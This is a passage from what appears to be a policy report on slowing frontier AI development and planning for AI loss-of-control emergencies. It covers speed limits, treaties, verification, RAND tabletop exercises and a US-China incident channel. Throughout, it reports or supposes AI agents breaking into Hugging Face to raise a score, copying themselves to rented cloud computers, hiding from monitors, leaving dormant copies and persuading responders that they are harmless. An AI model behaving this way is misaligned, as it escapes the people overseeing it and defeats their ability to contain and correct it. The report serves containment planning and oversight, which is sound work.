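OpenAI's fivefold threshold is easier to recognise but might come too late. In the earlier example, where progress becomes ten times faster over 18 months, the pace passes five times its starting level at month 16. Waiting several months to confirm this would take the company past the tenfold point. The pace could already be above its 2024 level when the 18 months begin, in which case it would reach the threshold sooner. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, could also appear earlier, but someone would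 have to judge whether an agent qualified.

### Conditions for continuing

A government could require companies to show that it is safe to continue, instead of waiting for a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that AI companies cannot yet match that rigour.

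In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for industry-wide safety requirements enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared requirements exist.

OpenAI set out its position on self-improvement in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations of better AI on their own, is not happening today. He adds that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". This position leaves room for the automated AI researcher that OpenAI is trying to build, which would work under human supervision. As AI systems do more of the work, that supervision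 could become a formality without anyone deciding to make the research fully autonomous. The policy therefore needs a test of whether people still understand and direct the research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made more specific proposals. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on safety could keep up. His main reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown severe misalignment, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles for legislation:

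- Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have the same kind of access as employees.
- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
- Companies could not train or use more capable models unless their safeguards had improved to match.

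The most important difference between Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's is who can block a model. Under OpenAI's policy blueprint, the US government's testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not approve or block them, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The international standards that OpenAI proposed in September would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements either, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Amodei's version is closer to a complete trigger than OpenAI's proposals, which include a threshold and a measurement but give nobody outside the company a duty to act on them.

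### Speed limits

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod" for the loop in which AI improves AI, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four models a year. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would allow up to 26 models a year.

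In the simple growth model, letting improved systems join the research only once every three months delayed the tenfold acceleration by nine months. A strict 90-day wait would delay it by at least as much. This delay would be useful, the rule is fairly easy to check, and evaluators could use each wait to test the new model.

But a waiting period limits the number of new generations, not how much each one improves, so each could still be a much bigger jump than the last. It also requires a definition of "new model" that covers gradual adjustments, so the wait would have to start after any substantial gain in ability.

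The other kind of speed limit applies to capability. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further and propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. Society could raise the limits as safety techniques improved.

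Any such limit needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures are based on its private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The idea is reasonable but at an early stage, and nobody could use it as a trigger yet.

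### Pausing and isolating particular work

A government that doubted a company's control of its AI would not have to shut down everything the company runs, because most of what customers use AI for, such as medicine and banking, does not build better AI. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause specific AI research workloads in data centres, and procedures that the operators and AI companies agree on beforehand.

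OpenAI's experience after the attack on Hugging Face shows why slowing or stopping AI development takes preparation. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then had to examine the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it ran smaller tests.

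An outside regulator would find this much harder than the company did. It would need a current list of what each cluster was doing, the legal power to give the order, and a contact who could carry it out at night. Someone would also have to check that the research had not moved to chips that supposedly serve customers. A fixed limit on computing power for research would make that easier to spot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that governments could require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

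Governments could also let risky research continue only in isolation. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring some tests and uses of automated researchers to take place on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to any others. An AI system could then not copy itself to the internet, and the model would be harder to steal. Companies would first have to build isolated computing clusters and load them with the data and software that researchers normally download. Isolation does not protect against a system that sabotages the research itself, because people will still take the results out and use them.

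### Slowing now or later

Christiano wants companies to slow down now so that they can build the safeguards they would need to stop later. A company that does not know what its agents are doing will not know when to stop. If its models could be stolen, pausing its own work may not stop the technology. If building these safeguards takes six months, a company that starts during an intelligence explosion may finish too late.

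Anthropic is doing something similar on a small scale. It delayed the pretraining of its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety or security was not good enough by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and plans to move over 100 more. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

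The opposite argument is that a pause is most useful near the dangerous point. A six-week pause holds back six weeks of progress at today's pace, but 60 weeks' worth at ten times that pace. Researchers would also have better AI to help them during a later pause, and would learn more from systems that closely resembled the dangerous ones. A company or country that uses part of its lead on an early pause has less left for a later one.

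An early pause has another drawback if factories keep producing chips. Kokotajlo warns that if companies stopped just before an intelligence explosion and the agreement later collapsed, they might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The explosion would then be faster than the one they had postponed.

These are good reasons not to use up the whole pause now. But saving it for later works only if people can tell when the dangerous point is near and can stop when they reach it, and the events of July 2026 cast doubt on both. A moderate slowdown, lasting until companies have reliable monitoring and have practised stopping, therefore seems better than a long early pause or none. A company that could build those safeguards without slowing down would have less reason to do so, but OpenAI said meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

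According to InfoCom, OpenAI repeated in November that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It said the suspension had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Few companies will keep holding back unless their rivals are required to do the same.

### Laws and international agreements

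Some US legislators want to go much further than the companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Responding to Amodei's second essay, he said people "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

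A ban on self-improvement would have to specify how much AI help counts as self-improvement, which OpenAI's policy leaves vague. AI already helps with almost every part of AI research, so a ban on all such help would stop most of the industry. A ban on only full automation could leave a company free to automate 99% of the work.

No American law could stop research in China. In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade, but it might be enough for governments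 to agree on definitions and start developing ways to verify a later deal.

Verification means checking that everyone is following the rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) consider how countries could do this, without exposing one another's secrets, for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They identify six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

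With several independent checks, no single one has to be perfect. If a cheat had a 50% chance of getting past each of six checks, and the checks really were independent, the chance of getting past all six would be about 1.6%. But nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. Baker and colleagues also warn that the system would need protection against abuse. Building and testing the devices is worth starting early, because it takes years and commits nobody to a particular treaty.

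### A full plan and a stricter treaty

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo leads. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. The two countries would make the deal in 2028 or 2029 and later bring in every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check that it did.

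Plan A has four principles. The countries would ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that progress stayed closer to its historical pace. They would publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced AI, including training methods, but keep customers' conversations private. They would let companies in several countries reach similar abilities, so that no single project could dominate. And they would make the build-up of computing power reversible, in case the deal collapsed.

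If companies kept adding chips throughout the agreement, its collapse could set off an even faster race. Plan A's last and most unusual principle is therefore that each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Either each side would hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or the countries would build abroad, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

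In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development once AI outperformed top human experts. By then they would have AI systems monitoring one another and teams constantly trying to defeat the safeguards. They would use interpretability and better training to make the expert-level systems honest and cooperative, then set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade for this work. If the AI systems failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Many companies hope for the same gradual handover, but this plan allows years instead of months for each step.

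The plan estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. It also estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. It argues that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

That last claim is plausible only while the open projects keep improving. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a project with 1% of the world's chips could do in about two and a half years what all the world's chips can do today. Publishing training methods would help a secret project too. This is tolerable under Plan A, because the legitimate projects would also improve, but it would not be under a complete halt.

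For that reason, MIRI's proposed treaty restricts research as well as chips. Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a small hidden cluster would not achieve much with today's methods.

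| | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Around 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | Not until it is safe, with no target date |
| Training | Continues at a slower pace up to expert level | Stops above a low limit |
| AI research | Continues in public | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| Chips | More every year, with a way to destroy the new ones | Registered and monitored |
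| Use of existing AI | Continues and expands | Continues |

The treaty is safer if everyone obeys it, because nobody would build the systems that people might lose control of. But it would require more of governments, which would have to police ideas as well as hardware and give up most of the benefits of more capable AI while it lasted. A secret project would also be more dangerous under a halt, because it could take the lead without outpacing anyone. Plan A allows much more progress and therefore more risk. It also relies on trusting expert-level AI systems, which people do not yet know how to do.

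Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower could still favour preparing the verification equipment, which would be useful for either agreement.

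### If a rival keeps going

The usual objection to a slowdown is that a rival will overtake whoever stops. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

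The objection also influences people who take the danger seriously. Pachocki does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, at least in the short term. Yet OpenAI focuses on automating that research because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. If every leading company reasons like this, they will all go faster than they think is wise.

One reply is that the leader can slow down a little without losing its lead. Amodei wants to stop China from getting advanced chips, chip-making equipment and remote access to data centres, so that American companies keep their lead and can use some of it for safety. The lead may be short. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

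Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China insisted on racing anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Lifland's reasoning is better than Amodei's if alignment takes years, but the American lead might be enough if it takes months.

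The United States could also start slowing down alone without giving up its whole lead. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and research, so slower progress in America would slow China as well. This would probably reduce how much of its lead the United States lost by slowing down early, but Chinese companies would not have to stop when American ones did, so the lead would still shrink.

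A more basic reply is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. Kokotajlo makes this point in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb is very unlikely to turn on its owner, and a president cannot easily use one to become a dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could turn on its owner and could help a president become a dictator, so a country has selfish reasons to hold back. He expects cooperation to look less like a single treaty and more like the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War, when they worked together while spying on each other. This argument will persuade only governments that believe the danger is real, and so far neither the American nor the Chinese government has acted as if it does.

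Governments might also stop each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each country expects this, none would try to race ahead. According to the paper, the threat already exists to some extent, and governments could make it more stable by explaining what would provoke each step and by building data centres far from cities.

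This answers the race objection without requiring trust, but it could easily go wrong. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. From outside, a software-driven intelligence explosion might look like ordinary research in a data centre. A government with poor information could attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. The country under attack might doubt that the attacker would stop at computer chips, especially if its own army used the same data centres. Fear of falling permanently behind could also lead a government to strike sooner than it would over almost any other technology.

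Plan A's kill switches are meant to keep the threat while removing most of the violence, but they require the kind of agreement that deterrence is supposed to replace. Chan and colleagues want countries to make clear whether and how they would respond if a rival scaled up automated AI research, and to practise with war games. Clear warnings would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but a government that had issued one publicly would find it harder to back down.

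## What would an emergency plan for a loss of control contain?

An emergency plan would set out how to recognise a loss of control, how to judge its severity, who may declare an emergency, what that person may shut down, whom to tell, and when it is safe to turn systems back on. Some companies and governments have parts of such a plan, but the United States has no federal plan, and China's rules deal mostly with smaller incidents. With a good plan, people could contain AI systems that still depend on computers they can find and switch off. The plan would probably fail against a superintelligence that had spread before anyone noticed.

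### Detection

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, looks for gaps at each stage of an incident. It finds no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards would affect those abilities, or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. Open models may go unmonitored, since anyone can download and change them.

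A plan should therefore list the observations that count as a possible loss of control and say who collects them. An AI company might notice a strange file transfer, and a cloud provider might notice a new customer renting an unusual number of chips, but neither observation would be alarming alone. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest that authorities and cloud providers watch together for signs that an AI system is copying itself.

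Most alarms would be false. Suppose monitors check 10,000 computing clusters once a day and wrongly raise an alarm 0.1% of the time. That makes ten false alarms a day, so if a real incident happened once a year, only about one alarm in 3,650 would be real. The response to a single alarm has to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, or people will soon ignore alarms.

### A scale of severity

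Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) built its scale from 12 concrete scenarios found in 130 published works. It compared them by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). The scenarios fell into the three degrees described earlier: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control when the economic damage is large enough for the US government to treat the event as a national one.

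Officials already use that threshold, which is a practical advantage. In the first hours, though, persistence would be a better measure than damage, because an AI system could copy itself to a dozen countries before it did any harm.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University reserves response plans for incidents where regaining control is extremely costly but possible. Where it is impossible, people can only try to prevent the incident beforehand. He also separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system deliberately works against people. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. People can end such an accident by breaking the links between the systems, but a system working against them adapts to their attempts to stop it.

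He also proposes three classes of response:

| Class | Accident | AI system working against people |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic stops and human approval at one company or site | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: serious limits | Regulators order shutdowns and divide up national networks | Authorities cut off computing power and networks, and coordinate with other countries |
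| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries shut systems down together | Authorities shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage |

Responders may not know which column applies. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked like adversaries, but they were mainly trying to get a better score. It would be safer to assume an adversary until the evidence shows otherwise, because restarting systems too early could undo the whole response.

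### Who declares an emergency

Most importantly, Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks do not agree on how to raise the alarm. OpenAI has since given its staff 30 minutes to disprove an alarm before they pause the activity, but that rule covers only its own systems.

Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities use a class of containment once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment itself would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but it could be far too slow. Suppose shutting down a group of data centres would cost $5 billion, and an incident has done $10 million of damage, with the total doubling every hour. Authorities following this rule would wait about nine hours, until the damage reached $5 billion, before shutting the data centres down.

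A better rule looks ahead. Let p be the probability that the incident is real and will grow, D the further damage that containment would prevent, and C the cost of containment. Authorities should act when:

p × D > C

If D is $200 billion and C is $5 billion, they should act as soon as p passes 2.5%. Nobody would know these numbers exactly during an emergency, but officials could agree on rough values beforehand. They could also lower C by preparing backup systems. If these reduced the cost to $1 billion, a shutdown would be worthwhile once p passed 0.5%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to approve drastic steps if they know that society can survive them.

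Who decides should depend on what is at stake. A duty officer could stop one company's agents, a regulator could suspend a cloud region, and only the head of government could shut down a power grid. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, but he admits that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. A plan can't remove this conflict between confidence and speed, but it can specify in advance what evidence would be enough and who decides if the head of government can't be reached.

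### Containment

An AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and at global scale it also needs factories and robots. Containment means cutting it off from these, starting with the measures that do the least harm to people. Somani and colleagues say that ordinary security tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of large resources before anyone detects it.

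Some containment can happen before an emergency. Apollo Research recommends that an organisation review where it uses an AI system and what tools and permissions the system has, then remove whatever the task does not need. The organisation can do this without knowing how capable or well-intentioned the system is. For example, if a hospital assistant can read appointments but cannot change prescriptions, responders have less to shut down.

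For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They would face fairly little political resistance, because governments already accept them elsewhere. If a circuit breaker itself failed, it would disconnect the AI by default. That is sensible for a research cluster but could kill people in a hospital, so essential services would need a way to run without AI before anyone connected them to a circuit breaker.

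### Communication and recovery

During an incident, an AI company would have to reach its cloud providers, its government and other developers whose models might have the same fault. Its contact list should include a way to confirm who is calling, since an AI system could imitate a voice or send a false order. It should also include a way to communicate without using the affected networks. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that some international bodies already have crisis arrangements they could use without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

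Recovery begins with making sure the AI system will not come back. Gruetzemacher warns that if people lift containment while the threat still exists, they will face the same emergency again. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies behind, or persuade the people containing it that it was harmless. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. Authorities could also keep some networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he thinks they would be unlikely to accept the cost unless the damage had been close to existential.

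A good recovery would be quick, but it would also avoid leaving one company or ruler with permanent emergency powers, which would be a new danger. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that look for failures without punishing the people involved, because staff are more honest when they do not fear blame. Companies and agencies would then rehearse what they had learned.

### RAND's exercises

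RAND has tested how officials might respond with no plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a tabletop game called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The sessions needed no preparation. The 50 players, in groups of 11 to 14, included 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the principals of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

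In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous.

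Players did find some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they did not know which were most at risk, or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the many companies that make and run them.

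The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories, with no known motive. Every group now wanted to attack them, but none knew what would work. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also thought cooperation with China was vital and wished a private channel for it already existed. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspicious machines. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

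Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by then. They wanted three things in place before a crisis: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan, particularly for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a plan.

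*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a companion game, Two Moonshots, about a race between the United States and China. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

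These games are useful for finding conflicting decisions and missing tools. They cannot show how likely such a crisis is, and Robot Insurgency cannot show whether a plan would have helped, because no group had one. RAND's notetakers were also looking for plans and abilities that players lacked, and unsurprisingly found some. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so nothing the players did in the first could have stopped the agents from spreading in the second. Some of the pessimism was therefore built into the game. Smith and colleagues intend to give future groups ready-made plans to criticise, which would be a better test.

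### China and the United States

China has the more complete emergency system on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases, which Zhang and colleagues apply to AI:

| Phase | What it could involve for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to dangerous abilities, and direct lines between companies and officials |
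| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests, and a watch for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspending access to dangerous models and reporting the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations, new safeguards and rehearsals |

The right-hand column is mostly proposals. In September 2025, China's standards committee for cybersecurity issued guidelines that use the four phases, ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. But the guidelines are written for companies that offer generative AI services, and China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. A separate, non-binding framework does mention loss of human control.

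China can act quickly when it wants to. After an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, partly because it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. The authorities knew whom to contact, but telling offices to stop using a program is much easier than removing one that resists.

American preparations are more scattered. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to examine how the federal government could detect and respond to threats from AI, including a loss of control. As of 2026, California and New York have laws on reporting AI incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with American officials on emergency planning, argues that "reporting is not response", because no federal plan covers what happens once an AI system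 crosses a dangerous threshold.

The Trump administration prefers innovation to regulation, and the think tank CNAS (2025) argues that an emergency plan is compatible with that preference. It also argues that uncertainty about the danger makes a fast response more important. Such a plan places few limits on companies until someone uses it, so it should be easier to agree on than most AI policy.

### The channel for AI incidents

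Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a line to Beijing, and the United States may soon have one. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments' statements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

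In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. It cites the writer Christopher LaRoche, who warns of the same problem the Robot Insurgency players faced: without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

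A new channel between the United States and China is worth having because the existing ones are slow and unreliable. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that a defence phone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The existing lines also aren't staffed by people who could judge what an AI incident means.

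The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. According to Lawfare, it followed the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments found ordinary diplomatic messages too slow. Countries have not yet had such a scare over AI, so they have less reason to take the details seriously. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain such arrangements if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both see practical value. A regular test message about an invented incident would meet all three conditions.

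When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would help if an AI incident looked like an attack, since someone would have to approve a counterattack and could use the channel first. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported during the meeting that the two countries had yet to settle how the channel would work.

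### One incident, hour by hour

An invented example shows which decisions people would have to make in advance. Late on a Friday, a monitor at an American AI company signals that a research agent has copied itself to computers rented from a cloud provider. Suppose the number of places with a copy doubles every three hours if nobody acts.

| Hour | Places with a copy if nobody acts | Without a plan | With a plan |
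|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Engineers argue about whether the alarm is false and try to reach their manager | The duty officer has 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false |
| 1 | 1 | The manager wants an executive's approval before stopping an expensive project | The duty officer has stopped the company's agents and called the government's duty desk |
| 3 | 2 | The cloud provider cannot tell whether the company's call is genuine and asks for a court order | The provider confirms the caller's identity and suspends the account, as its contract allows. It finds signs of a second copy in China |
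| 6 | 4 | Several agencies each think another is in charge | A named official declares a Class 1 incident and alerts Beijing in an agreed format |
| 12 | 16 | A Chinese company finds an American AI system on its computers, and Beijing suspects an attack | Chinese officials have isolated the second copy and confirmed this to Washington |
| 24 | 256 | Rumours spread, and some people start unplugging equipment | The government explains what happened and which services are still off |
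| 72 | Millions | The company restarts its agents because customers are complaining | The agents stay off until an outside team has checked for hidden copies |

Early action matters so much because responders have to find and remove every copy, and a single remaining copy could start the process again. If they have an independent 99% chance of removing each copy, they have a 98% chance of removing both when there are two, but only about an 8% chance of removing them all when there are 256.

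Some of this work can be improvised during the incident. Engineers can work out what went wrong, and officials can write most of a public statement in an hour. But a government can't create legal authority over a cloud provider at that point, or agree with a rival government on what an alert means after that rival has found the intruder. The test for restarting also has to be set beforehand, because by the third day everyone will be tired and losing money.

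The example favors the plan by assuming that the alarm goes off at once, everyone follows instructions, and the copies spread slowly at first. In July, OpenAI's own alert came eight days after its agents had got into Hugging Face. A plan that started that late would have been little better than no plan against a system that was trying to spread. Real copies would need money and computing power, though, so they could not keep doubling for long.

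### When such a plan would stop working

Emergency plans would stop working once an AI system could hide until it had spread widely, keep running on equipment that authorities could not find or shut down, and outplan the people and defensive AI sent against it. Superhuman hacking, deception and planning could be enough for this, even if the system were not superintelligent in every field. A superintelligence that had spread before anyone noticed would almost certainly be past this point. The systems in the known incidents had not reached it, since people regained control each time.

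How far an AI system has spread matters as well as how capable it is. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a highly capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. A plan could work in that window if people acted quickly. But a swarm of fairly simple agents on millions of home devices might be very hard to remove. Detection is likely to be the first part of a plan to fail because, as Ajeya Cotra has warned, AI systems may soon be able to hide what they are doing even inside an AI company.

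People could push this limit back. Gruetzemacher argues that if they can rely on physical and mathematical constraints that a superintelligence cannot get around, they do not have to outsmart it. For instance, every large power station could have a shutdown switch that no software can override, and robots could stop working unless they regularly received a code from equipment under human control. Engineers could start on these measures now, without waiting for anyone to solve alignment.

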